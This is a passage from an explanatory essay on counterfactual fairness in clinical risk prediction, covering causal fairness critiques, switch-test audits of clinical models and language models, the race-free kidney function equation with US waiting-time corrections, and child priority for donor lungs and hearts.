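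No real model can identify those four people in advance, so in this example a model would have to give all 100 the prediction they would have received outside the group, and the two criteria have the same result. The alternative should make more difference where a model can predict individual outcomes well.

Pfohl and colleagues tested their criterion on the records of 129,633 adults admitted to hospital at Stanford from 2010 onwards. Their models predicted whether a patient would stay for at least seven days (20% did) or die in hospital (2.3%), using data available at the end of the first day. The true causal relationships were unknown, so the team trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that summarises each record as a set of hidden factors and can generate new records from them. They used it to create a version of each patient in every other racial or ethnic group. They then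 trained the prediction models with a penalty for giving different predictions to two versions of a patient when both had the same outcome.

For long stays, the AUC fell only from 0.851 to about 0.84, however strong the penalty was. For deaths, it fell from 0.893 to 0.80, but it was already 0.859 with the penalty set to zero. Over a third of the loss therefore probably came from other changes, such as removing race from the inputs or training on generated patients.

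Without the penalty, the model for long stays predicted a lower risk for Black patients, on average, when the team switched them to any other group and kept the outcome the same. It predicted a higher risk for patients from other groups when they were switched to Black. Even a modest penalty removed most of these differences, but this result holds only for the patients the autoencoder generated. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder can reproduce the records well and still be wrong about what would happen if a patient's group changed. If it is wrong, a model that passes their test may be unfair in reality.

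Three years later, two of the team were less hopeful about technical solutions. Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022), a policy brief by Pfohl, Agata Foryciarz and Nigam Shah, summarises tests of three notions of fairness on three large datasets. Reducing the differences between demographic groups made the models perform worse on several measures. Pfohl and colleagues recommend involving patient groups in model design, and say that in some settings it may be better not to use a model. The tests concerned fairness between groups, so they don't settle whether the individual criterion is workable. Gao and colleagues found that, in health, researchers had still explored causal definitions of fairness much less than other definitions.

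### Blocking some routes and keeping others

Both criteria count every influence of the attribute on the prediction, but some of these influences may be acceptable. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, report that the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, because more women had applied to departments with many applicants for each place.

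Sex could therefore influence admission directly or through the choice of department. Kusner and colleagues propose a *path-dependent* version of counterfactual fairness. Someone first lists the unfair routes, and the prediction must then stay the same when the attribute changes along those routes only, while facts that lie on none of them keep their actual values. At Berkeley, they would treat the route through choice of department as fair, on the grounds that applicants make that choice freely. Someone who thinks that schools push girls towards certain subjects might list it as unfair.

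*The Causal Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) defines the effect along a chosen set of routes as the change in the outcome's probability when the attribute changes along those routes and keeps its original value along all the others. In the readmission example, belonging to the group adds three points through missed follow-up appointments and one through living alone. If developers block both routes, the prediction for a robust patient is the same whether or not the patient belongs to the group. If they block only the appointments route, a gap of one point remains, and if they block neither, the gap is four points.

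Which of these gaps is fair depends on which differences between groups people think it right to keep, and on the decision being made, so the calculation alone can't show it. A hospital choosing whom a nurse should visit at home needs the whole four-point gap if nothing else is going to change, because patients who miss their appointments are more likely to return. A planner who wanted to know the risk without the gap in follow-up could equalise follow-up care without changing anyone's group.

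Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023), in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, discuss a case in which blocking every route gives the wrong answer. A company needs a fluent Spanish speaker and sets a language test, which Simon, a non-Hispanic applicant, fails. He would have passed if he had been Hispanic, so the test is not counterfactually fair, but it does not seem unfair to him.

Loi and colleagues conclude that counterfactual fairness is not a complete theory of fairness, but they defend a narrower claim, that a process discriminates against someone only if the person's chance of the same treatment would have been different in another socially important group. If a company buys machines that only people at least 1.75 metres tall can operate, many women lose jobs they would probably have kept as men. This meets the condition, although the purchase might still be justified, for instance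 by safety rules. Now suppose that a parole board considers only age, and that male and female prisoners differ in age for reasons unrelated to sex. Women may then get parole less often, but no woman would have been a different age as a man. Loi and colleagues would therefore not call this discrimination, though the system could be unfair in some other way.

### Whether race and sex can change on their own

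The second of the three steps assumes that someone can change a patient's race or sex and then work out what else would change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute this. Their argument concerns causal diagrams, which show causes and effects as separate items joined by arrows, and it has four parts:

1. To calculate the effect of one route, a modeller must be able to alter one arrow and leave the others as they are. Causal researchers call this assumption *modularity*.
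2. Modularity makes sense for sex only if sex is a trait that a person has independently of its supposed effects, in the way that someone has size 8 feet.
3. Many of the supposed effects, such as what others expect of women and the work women do, are in fact part of what it means to be a woman in a given society.
4. A modeller who removes these effects is therefore no longer dealing with sex as a social category, and the result does not show whether anyone was treated unfairly because of it.

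Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest diagrams that show what makes up a social group instead of what the group causes. People could then debate which ways of acting on the group's social meaning are wrong. This might help a court decide whether discrimination took place, but it is hard to see how a doctor could get a risk estimate from it.

The argument depends mostly on its third part, which seems stronger for some attributes than for others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish bodily features, such as hormones and chromosomes, from sex as a social status. The question of how hormones affect heart disease is fairly clear, but asking how a Black patient would have fared as a white one is much less clear, because it could involve ancestry, skin colour, income, neighbourhood or how doctors behave.

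Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that even someone who accepts such questions must decide which imagined world to use. A common approach is to use the worlds most similar to the real one, but similarity is vague, and different ways of judging it can give contradictory answers. For instance, a modeller could imagine the Black patient as a white person who lives in the same neighbourhood and has the same overcrowded clinic, or as one who lives where white people more typically live. Either world could count as more similar, and the predicted risk might differ between them. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask modellers to state these choices openly.

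Kusner and colleagues reply that denying that race and sex can be causes is counterproductive. In their view, "if this person had been of another race" is shorthand for many more specific changes. Each change might be possible on its own, even if nobody could make them all at once. Researchers have tested one of them by putting randomly chosen names on job applications, which changes the race that an employer perceives. The reply works best when someone writes out the specific changes, but the shorthand then adds little.

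In 2014 the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed an approach that does not require imagining anyone as a different race. They ask how much of a health difference between racial groups would remain if a changeable condition, such as income, had the same distribution in each group. In the readmission example, giving everyone the same follow-up care would leave one of the four points. The answer applies to groups, so it does not show whether a model treated a particular patient fairly. But a health service could act on it, and as with Tal's question, someone still has to choose which condition to equalise.

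### What data cannot confirm

Even if race and sex can be causes, Kusner and colleagues concede that the causal model needed for the three steps makes counterfactual assumptions that are generally impossible to test, even with experiments on every variable. Infinitely many causal models can fit the same data.

The first version of the readmission example, in which the group has no effect on risk, shows how this could matter. It assumed that a robust member of the group would also have been robust outside it. The records would be the same if belonging to the group made every frail person robust and every robust person frail. A member with four visits and a risk of 8% would then have been frail outside the group, with four visits and a risk of 16%. The model that uses visits and group would have predicted 16% for this patient outside the group instead of 8%, so it would no longer be fair. This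 alternative is far-fetched, but the records can't rule it out because nobody observes the same patient both in the group and outside it.

Kusner and colleagues suggest treating any causal model as provisional. Where experts disagree, developers can look for predictions that are approximately fair under several rival models. This protects against an error in any one model, but not an error they all share. Predictions under equal care also depend on assumptions that the same data can't confirm, but treatment, unlike race, can be assigned at random in a trial.

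### Changing only the recorded group

Many studies described as counterfactual change only the entry for race or sex in the model's input and check whether the output changes. This shows how the model uses that entry, which can be worth knowing, but it does not test counterfactual fairness.

The two tests can give opposite results. In the first version of the readmission example, the visits-only model passes the switch test because it does not use group as an input, but it is not counterfactually fair. The model that uses visits and group is counterfactually fair under the original assumptions, but it fails the switch test. Changing the group entry for a member with four visits raises the prediction from 8% to 16%, because four visits suggest frailty in a person outside the group.

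Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, ran a switch test on a model that used 173,856 emergency department visits to predict which patients would wait at least 30 minutes. The model missed 15% of the long waits among Hispanic patients and 24% among non-Hispanic white patients. The researchers then changed Hispanic patients to white, women to men, and uninsured patients to insured, keeping all other entries the same. The model missed 21% of long waits overall, both before the switches and after each one.

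This suggests that the entries themselves had little influence on overall accuracy. But when the researchers changed a Spanish-speaking patient's entry from Hispanic to white, the data still listed the patient's language as Spanish, and the model used language to make its predictions. The test therefore can't show what the model would have predicted if the patient had grown up in another group.

### Switch tests of language models

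Researchers now run many such tests on large language models, which can recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a description of a patient. They edit the patient's race, sex or name and compare the answers. In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only the pronouns in about 69,000 items and compared GPT-4.1's reasoning for each version. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats a model's accuracy separately from the stability of its answers when the patient's described race or sex changes, since a model that scores well on medical questions may still give unstable answers.

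A changed answer is not in itself evidence of bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 cases from a medical exam. Changing the patient's gender altered 14.9% of its answers, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. They also re-examined an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to a patient's gender and to writing style. When they compared those effects with the effects of harmless rewording, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. Their method can detect bias, since it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

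The share of changed answers can also hide a problem because it does not show the direction of the changes. Changes caused by rewording may cancel out if some lead to more treatment and others to less. But if switching a patient from male to female changed just as many answers and always led to less treatment, women would be worse off. Yang and colleagues therefore also recommend measuring the direction of the effect.

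Studies in the United States have repeatedly found that doctors undertreat the pain of racial and ethnic minority patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 written cases. They described each patient as one of eight combinations of race and sex, either stating these outright or suggesting them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man in the same case showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In every comparison, pain ratings differed by less than one point on a ten-point scale.

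The results for opioids were less certain. In the first of their two studies, which covered four models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended a strong opioid. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. Switching models could therefore change the pain treatment of a hospital's patients more than these tests suggest a change in the patient's race would.

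Other tests have found larger effects. In an earlier audit by Young and Matthews, changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of emergency triage decisions, depending on the model. They also cite research in which a medical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of cases when researchers reran the same prompt, and in 17.9% of cases involving caution over controlled drugs. Without this baseline for repeated runs, it is hard to know how much of a switch test's result comes from the patient's gender.

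The wording of the switch also matters. Stating that a patient is Black may prompt a more guarded answer than using a name that suggests it, and one name can carry associations that others from the same group don't. Young and Matthews therefore used at least two names for each group in their own cases. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), another audit of triage, changes name and gender together in its main test and also changes each separately. These precautions help to identify what a model responds to, but they still change only the patient's description, not the life experiences associated with belonging to the group.

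### When the right answer should differ

Anyone running a switch test must also decide whether the answer should stay the same. *EQUITRIAGE* leaves out pregnancy and complaints of the testicles, ovaries, prostate or cervix, for which a change of gender would make no medical sense. Many other conditions are harder to judge, because sex or ancestry may change the chance of a disease without making it impossible. Yang and colleagues accept that a model should sometimes take such facts into account, and their method measures only how sensitive the model is to them.

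Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, put this question to physicians and health equity experts. These raters saw pairs of medical questions that differed only in a detail such as the patient's race, gender or location, along with answers by Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. They judged whether the ideal answers to the two questions should differ, whether the model's answers did differ, and whether those answers showed bias.

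The equity experts were more likely than the physicians to say that the ideal answers should differ. On the 102 pairs written by people, the equity experts reported bias in 18.3% of ratings and the physicians in 12.7%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias if the model's answers differed, which is the assumption behind a switch test. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, the similarity of the model's answers had no clear link to how much bias they reported.

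One question in a separate set of nine was about how to estimate kidney function. Med-PaLM 2 recommended formulas that adjust the result for race, although newer recommended formulas leave race out. Most raters did not report bias in these answers. A switch test would flag the older formulas because they give different results for a Black and a white patient with the same blood test. Whether that difference is an error depends on a medical judgement about race that even the expert raters did not apply consistently.

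## When a diagnosis under other conditions matters for allocation

Tal gives a child's age as an example of a condition not worth equalising, because it makes little sense to allocate medical resources to children with asthma according to the diagnosis they would have received as adults. Most people would agree, but it is hard to say why, because health services do sometimes allocate resources by the result a patient would have had under other conditions. Since 2023, American hospitals have worked out what the old blood test results of Black patients waiting for a kidney would have been under a different formula, and have moved thousands of these patients up the list.

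### The child with asthma

Tal's reason is that medical resources, diagnostic criteria and treatment options differ too much between children and adults. All three differ for asthma. Children have their own wards and specialists. Very young children can rarely manage the breathing tests used to diagnose adults, so their diagnosis depends more on symptoms. Doses and some of the drugs also differ. One can test how much each difference contributes to the argument by imagining that it didn't exist and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

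If children and adults shared resources, such as the beds in one intensive care unit, the hospital would need a way to compare a child with an adult, which it does not need while their beds are separate. It could compare how much each patient would gain from a bed at their actual age. It could also use the diagnosis the child would have had as an adult, but that is usually a poor basis for comparison.

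If the diagnostic criteria were the same at every age, asking for a child's adult diagnosis would add little, since it would usually match the one the child already had. When the criteria differ, the reason for the difference matters. Doctors diagnose small children differently because small children have different airways and can't do the same tests. If doctors instead held one group to a stricter standard without a good physiological reason, a hospital trying to be fair would want to know the diagnosis under the other group's criteria. A difference in criteria therefore doesn't show by itself that a counterfactual diagnosis is irrelevant.

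The difference in treatment between children and adults seems to matter most to the argument. A diagnosis matters for allocation largely because it indicates which patients would benefit from which treatments. A child who would qualify for a drug as an adult gains nothing from being given priority for it now if the drug does not work in children. The argument could still hold if treatment were the same at both ages. Asthma often eases as children grow up, so an adult diagnosis could understate how much a child needs help now.

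### Three questions about a supposed condition

Tal does not turn the example into a general test. The three questions below are a reconstruction from this example and the transplant cases that follow, not a list that Tal gives:

1. Is the supposed condition well defined, so that two people working separately would suppose the same thing?
2. Does it change only how the patient's need was measured, or does it change the need itself?
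3. Would the resource work in the same way for the actual patient as for the supposed one?

The asthma example does badly on all three. "This child as an adult" could mean the same person in 20 years or an adult with the child's present illness. Either way, the patient's lungs change along with the diagnosis, and a treatment that suits the imagined adult may not suit the child.

The pneumonia doctors' question about equal care is better suited to allocation. Answering it requires defining "the same care", but it leaves each patient's illness on arrival unchanged, and an intensive care bed would have the effect on the actual patient that the prediction assumes.

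Whether a diagnosis under other conditions matters can also depend on the decision. In Tal's skin cancer example, the supposed condition is that doctors diagnose Black and white patients equally well. A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy is concerned with a cancer the patient may have now. If doctors have already found the cancer at a late stage, the stage at which they would have found it under better care is a poor guide to treatment, because an operation that cures an early tumour may not cure this one. That earlier stage might still matter to a court deciding on compensation.

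### Race in the estimate of kidney function

In the kidney case, a counterfactual result guided allocation. Doctors describe kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly involves injecting a tracer and collecting timed samples of blood and urine, so doctors usually rely on an estimate, the eGFR. They calculate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove. In the United States, adults can start building up waiting time for a donated kidney when their eGFR falls to 20 or below, or when they start dialysis.

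For about two decades, the standard equations also multiplied the result for patients recorded as Black, by 1.210 in a widely used equation from 2000 and by 1.159 in its 2009 successor. The justification was that Black people have more muscle on average and so produce more creatinine. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call this a misconception with no evidence behind it. Because of the multiplier, a Black patient's creatinine had to rise further than a white patient's before the eGFR fell to 20.

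Take a 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine level of 3.3 milligrams per decilitre. For men with creatinine above 0.9, the 2009 equation is:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

The equation gives him an eGFR of 22, so he does not qualify. Without the last term, the result is 19 and he does. Removing the term would also qualify every other Black patient whose reported eGFR was above 20 but at most about 23.2. A reported eGFR that falls by 1.5 units a year takes about two years to drop from 23.2 to 20.

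In 2021 the kidney researcher Lesley Inker and colleagues published a new equation without race. They did not simply delete the multiplier, but refitted the remaining terms to data from Black and non-Black people together. For the same men, the equation became:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

This gives the 60-year-old an eGFR of 21, so he would still not qualify. Refitting lowers Black patients' results by less than deleting the multiplier does, and raises everyone else's. "The result without race" is therefore not well defined until someone specifies which equation without race to use.

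### Whether removing race made the estimate better

Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) checked the equations against directly measured kidney function in 311 Black adults with kidney disease whose measured GFR was between 15 and 45 (*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*). The table shows the 2009 equation's average difference from measured GFR, with and without the race multiplier. A plus sign means the equation overestimated kidney function.

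| Measured GFR | Error with the multiplier | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 20 | +4.8 | +1.7 |
| 20 to 25 | +5.1 | +1.3 |
| 25 to 30 | +2.8 | −1.4 |
| 30 to 35 | +3.7 | −1.3 |
| 35 to 40 | +3.7 | −1.9 |
| 40 to 45 | −0.1 | −5.9 |

Close to the transplant threshold, the multiplier made Black patients look healthier than they were. Zelnick and colleagues also followed a larger group of 1,616 Black adults and estimated that the median time until their eGFR fell below 20 was 13.9 years with the multiplier and 12.0 without it. But at a measured GFR of 40 to 45, the equation with the multiplier was almost exactly right, and removing the multiplier made the estimate 5.9 units too low. The figures nearest the threshold come from few people, 20 in the lowest band and 44 in the next.

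People who wanted race removed had reasons besides accuracy at the threshold. Race is a social category, and the recorded race may be the patient's own description or a clinician's guess. A single multiplier treats all Black people as having the same extra muscle, including frail patients who have lost much of their muscle. Obayemi and colleagues add that a yes-or-no entry for race leaves out ancestry and social circumstances.

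However, Obayemi and colleagues report that some experts saw the removal of race as an unscientific concession to campaigners for racial justice. The substantive objection is that an equation without race makes errors in opposite directions for the two groups. In its developers' tests, the 2021 equation was typically 3.6 units too low for Black people and 3.9 units too high for others. A doctor can unnecessarily cut a drug dose or turn away a willing kidney donor if the estimate is too low, and can refer a patient late if it is too high. After 2021, the risk of late referral shifted towards patients who are not Black.

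An equation that leaves out race can also be inaccurate. Zelnick and colleagues tested one based on cystatin C, a protein in the blood, that had never included race. At a measured GFR of 20 to 25, its estimates were 6.2 units too high, a larger error than that of the creatinine equation with the race multiplier.

On this evidence, the case for removing the multiplier is strong for transplant listing, which depends on eGFR values near 20. It is weaker for decisions that depend on values in the forties, such as some drug doses. But laboratories generally report one eGFR for all these purposes, so a choice that suits transplant listing also affects drug dosing.

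### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, acted in two steps. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, a presentation from the official transplant registry by Lyden, Miller and colleagues, gives the dates. On 27 July 2022, the OPTN prohibited equations that include race but let hospitals use any other. On 5 January 2023, it began to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equations had delayed. Hospitals had until 3 January 2024 to notify everyone on their lists and submit the corrections, and they must still check newly listed patients. Other accounts sometimes give different dates. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*, for instance, puts the second step in December 2023, eleven months after it took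 effect.

To obtain a correction, a hospital must document that a patient's eGFR was above 20 with race in the equation and would have been 20 or below without it. The patient's waiting time then starts from the date of that test. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where Obayemi and colleagues studied the process, staff looked for old laboratory reports that gave two results, one for African American patients and one for everyone else. On such a report, the 60-year-old's results would have been 22 and 19, which would qualify him for a correction even though his eGFR is 21 under the 2021 equation.

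This use of a counterfactual does well on the three questions. Once the hospital has chosen an equation, the condition is precise, because the blood sample, age and sex stay the same and only the calculation changes. Nobody has to imagine the patient's life as a white person, so the objections to treating race as something one can change do not apply. Changing only the recorded race is enough here, because the harm came from how the equation used that entry. The correction also doesn't change the patient's illness or how well a donated kidney would work.

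The correction is less exact about time. Starting waiting time on the date of the test assumes that the patient would have joined the list that day, an assumption not made for other patients. When a candidate's qualifying test came before registration, waiting time normally starts at registration (Li 2024, *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*). Suppose a Black patient and a white patient both had an eGFR of 19 without the multiplier in 2018, and both registered in 2021. The Black patient, whose reported result in 2018 was 22, could gain three years of waiting time, while the white patient would gain none.

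This is reasonable to defend, because in 2018 a white patient's doctor could see that the patient qualified, while a Black patient's doctor saw a figure that gave no reason to refer. Nobody can reconstruct when each referral would have happened. Still, for some patients the correction probably exceeds the delay the equation caused.

Many other patients cannot get the correction because the laboratory results they need as proof were lost or never existed. Obayemi and colleagues reviewed 274 Black patients at Northwestern whom the national system had identified as candidates for a correction. Of these, 109 were credited with more waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years, a mean of 2.7 years and a range from one month to 21 years. Another 104 had no laboratory results that met the requirements. The remaining 61 had already received a transplant, left the list or died. Two other hospitals reported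 success rates of 26% and 54.3%, compared with about 40% at Northwestern.

The patients who gained nothing were more likely to have blood tests only from their time on dialysis, which was too late to show when they first qualified. Some had probably had earlier tests at an emergency department or a family doctor's practice, but the transplant centre could not see those records. Others may have had no earlier tests. Obayemi and colleagues note that people from ethnic minorities more often learn that they have kidney disease only when they need emergency dialysis. The correction therefore does least for the patients who had the worst access to care, even though they may have lost the most time. Obayemi and colleagues suggest paying staff to help patients find old results.

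### What happened to transplants

More Black patients received kidneys after the changes, but it is hard to tell how many of the extra transplants the changes caused. Li compares the years before and after July 2022 and reports that the chance of a transplant from a deceased donor within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9% for Black candidates and from 20.6% to 21.8% for white candidates. But for Asian candidates, whose eGFR had never had a race multiplier, it rose from 18.0% to 21.3%, as large an increase as for Black candidates. Deaths on the list fell in every group, and Li cautions that the fall among Black candidates may have had other causes. Li also can't separate the effects of the two policies, since the second began less than six months after the first.

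The clearest change was in how Black candidates qualified. Among those joining the list, the share who qualified by being on dialysis fell from 63% in the two years before July 2022 to 52% in the two years after, and more qualified through a laboratory value. The share who joined before starting dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%. A change in the eGFR should affect these figures directly, whereas a general increase in transplants would not obviously do so.

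Lyden and colleagues compared the 14 months before January 2023 with the 14 months after, using records of 166,099 adult candidates. They adjusted for age, insurance, time on dialysis and other characteristics. The transplant rate rose significantly for Black candidates, but they found no such trend in similar candidates who were not Black. Deaths on the waiting list did not appear to differ between the groups after the policy began.

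In March 2026 Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a longer follow-up in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) describes it as a quasi-experimental study of 181,314 candidates, meaning that the researchers compared groups before and after the change without random assignment. The data covered January 2022 to June 2025. More than 21,000 Black candidates received corrections, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a median gain of 1.7 years, compared with an average wait of three to five years. According to Boston Medical Center, the policy was followed by 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates.

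That is about half a percentage point, which looks small beside a gain of 1.7 years. One reason is that the figure covers all Black candidates, most of whom received no correction. According to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, its researcher Jesse Schold found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year. Another reason is that extra waiting time brings a transplant nearer but doesn't guarantee one. When Lyden and colleagues reported their results, most patients with corrections were still waiting.

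Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change in transplants from deceased donors for candidates who were not Black, according to HCPLive (2026), while transplant rates overall rose slightly. A specialist quoted in ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* concludes that correcting the injustice did not mean taking from others. This is too reassuring, because waiting time ranks patients against each other, so moving one patient up pushes someone else down. The extra transplants may have made up for this, or the losses may have been spread too thinly among other patients to detect.

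The same specialist says that getting onto the list is still the main obstacle, and according to the article's headline, transplant rates are now declining. It would not be surprising if the effect faded somewhat, because most of the corrections went to people already on the list, and as they receive transplants, fewer old delays remain to be corrected.

### Children who need adult lungs

Children and adults seldom compete for asthma care, but they do compete for organs. In 2013 an American child gained access to donor lungs by being treated as if she were older, which at first sight is what Tal's example rules out.

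Cystic fibrosis had destroyed the lungs of Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old in hospital in Philadelphia. The OPTN ranked patients aged 12 and over by a score that combined their expected survival with and without a transplant. It ranked younger children separately, partly because too few of them had received lungs for researchers to fit a reliable score. It offered these children lungs from adult donors only after older patients in the area. Sarah's family went to court, and in June 2013 a federal judge ordered the government to suspend the age rule for her. The OPTN then allowed a review board to list children under 12 a second time, as if they were 12. The adult lungs Sarah received that month failed, but a second pair worked.

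The condition was easy to apply, since staff could enter her test results into the existing score. The result was harder to interpret, because researchers had fitted the score to people aged 12 and over, and nobody could be sure that it predicted survival correctly for a ten-year-old. But supposing that she was 12 left her illness unchanged and placed her on the scale that already ranked the other people who could use the same lungs.

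Tal's premise about separate resources fails here, and the premise about treatment partly fails. Surgeons can trim adult lungs to fit some children. This was plausible for a ten-year-old but would not be for a baby, so the case for treating a child as a 12-year-old weakens as the child gets smaller. The assumed age of 12 mainly served to give children access to the adult list. In 2023 the OPTN replaced this system with one that gives patients under 18 points directly, so a child no longer needs an assumed age.

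### Children who need adult hearts

In Britain, a similar dispute about hearts led to a rule change in December 2026. Under the old rules, hearts from donors aged 16 or over went to adults in the urgent categories before urgent children. Doctors at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, asked for a review. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Fixed-term working group to review the allocation policy of donor hearts* (2025) concluded that the policy might disadvantage children, because 19% of children on the urgent list died within a year, compared with 12% of adults.

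The risk differed greatly among the children in the figures behind that conclusion. These figures come from NHS Blood and Transplant's *Wait List Outcomes and Post-Transplant Survival for Paediatric Heart Patients*, which covers urgent patients who joined the list between April 2018 and March 2023. Its count of deaths includes patients whom doctors removed from the list because they had become too ill.

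| Urgent patients | Number | Transplant within a year | Died within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 637 | 66% | 12% |
| All children | 165 | 50% | 19% |
| Children aged 11 or under | 133 | 46% | 23% |
| Children over 11 | 32 | 69% | 3% |
| Children under 30 kg | 122 | 44% | 25% |
| Children of 30 kg or more | 43 | 67% | 2% |

The older and heavier children, who can most easily take an adult heart, were already receiving transplants about as often as adults, and fewer of them died. These groups are small, and the figures don't show how long the children waited or how ill they became. But nearly all the deaths were among small children, and most adult hearts are too big for them.

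The working group answered that small children could benefit indirectly, because if more older children received adult hearts, more hearts from child donors would be left for younger ones. It seems that more adult hearts could go to children. NHS Blood and Transplant counted 435 adult hearts on offer in the nine months from December 2023, of which nine went to children.

NHS Blood and Transplant announced the new rules on 2 December 2026. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), children who urgently need a transplant will be offered suitable adult hearts ahead of adults from the following week, and the service expects child heart transplants to increase by a third. The newspaper also reports that these children had waited up to five times as long as adults in urgent need.

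Doctors had already classed these children as urgent, and the dispute was about what that status entitled them to. No one recalculated a diagnosis to make this change. Of the three questions, only the one about the resource matters much to the dispute. The difficulty is finding a heart that fits. One that fits appears to work well at any age, since more than 80% of patients in every group that NHS Blood and Transplant examined were alive a year after their transplant.

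The American kidney policy changed access to organs by correcting a measurement, while the British policy changes access directly. "Equal access" can mean several things. One proposal to the working group would have merged the adult and child lists and offered hearts by waiting time, giving adults and children who had waited equally long the same priority. But a small child at the front of the queue would still have to turn down most adult hearts. The new rule gives children higher priority than adults, which may bring their chances of surviving the wait closer together.

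Some of the arguments for giving children priority were not about equality. Members of the working group thought the public might want children to come before adults where the law allows. They believed the law permits using age when there is a clinical reason, as in the allocation of livers. But they judged it unfair to place urgent children ahead of "super-urgent" adults, the category for the most severely ill.

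Equalising death rates also does not necessarily reduce total deaths. Suppose that over those five years, ten more hearts had gone to urgent children instead of urgent adults. The share of children receiving a transplant would have risen by six percentage points, while the share of adults would have fallen by less than two, because there were almost four times as many adults. The gap between the groups would have narrowed, but ten adults would have lost their transplants. To know whether the change would have saved lives overall, we would need to predict how many of those adults would have survived the wait and how many of the children would have died without the hearts they received.

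## Which differences between groups should remain

Counterfactual predictions can inform a decision, but they don't determine which differences between groups are fair. People could accept every prediction behind Britain's new rule for donor hearts and still disagree about whether children and adults should have equal chances of surviving the wait. An *allowable difference* is a difference between groups that someone judges fair to keep, such as one due to medical need.

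Lung cancer screening shows why a fair prediction has to keep some differences between groups. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues applied a risk model to participants in an American screening trial. At the recommended threshold of a 2% risk of lung cancer, the model selects 74% of Black participants for a scan, 62% of white, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants. Selecting 62% of every group would require raising the threshold to about 2.6% for Black people and lowering it to 1.2% for Hispanic and Asian people. Some Black people who would benefit from a scan would then miss it, while low-risk Hispanic and Asian people would face false alarms and biopsies for little gain.

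The argument depends on the risk estimates being right and on a scan being worth having for everyone whose risk is above 2%. If both are true, the difference in screening rates should stay. Researchers attribute the higher risk among Black men partly to worse access to healthcare and greater exposure to carcinogens, but a higher risk can be a good reason for a difference in care even when its causes are unjust.

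### The Institute of Medicine's definition

*Unequal Treatment*, a 2003 report by the US Institute of Medicine, contains the best-known list of allowable differences in care. It defines disparities as racial or ethnic differences in the quality of care that are not due to access to care, clinical need, patients' preferences or the appropriateness of the treatment. It attributes these disparities to the way health systems and laws operate, and to prejudice, stereotyping and uncertainty among clinicians.

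The definition includes access because Congress had asked about differences that insurance and ability to pay could not explain. People who cite the definition often leave access out. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (Jackson, 2019) mentions only needs and preferences, and *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a 2026 study of dementia diagnosis, mentions only health status and clinical need.

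These versions can give quite different results. Suppose doctors operate on 60% of white patients with a heart condition and 45% of Black patients. Of the 15-point gap, 4 points come from differences in the disease, 1 from informed preferences, 5 from poorer insurance and 5 from other causes. The disparity is 5 points by the committee's wording, 10 by Jackson's summary and 11 by the dementia study's.

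Differences in clinical need can reflect earlier failures in care, even though need seems the safest difference to keep. *Unequal Treatment* reports that Black patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, had amputations at 3.6 times the rate of white patients. Many of these operations may have been necessary by the time a surgeon saw the patient, but better care years before might have prevented some of them. A comparison that adjusts for need on the day of surgery would count none of this as a disparity.

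### Declaring the choices before measuring

Jackson, an epidemiologist, asks analysts to state before they measure anything which variables they consider allowable, separately for outcomes and for decisions. In the example, a health system wants to narrow the gap in blood pressure control between Black and white patients by changing doctors' decisions to step up treatment. All the patients start with a systolic pressure of at least 140, and the outcome is whether it is still that high six months later. The table shows how Jackson would sort the variables.

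| Variable | Allowable when comparing outcomes? | Allowable when equalising treatment? |
|---|---|---|
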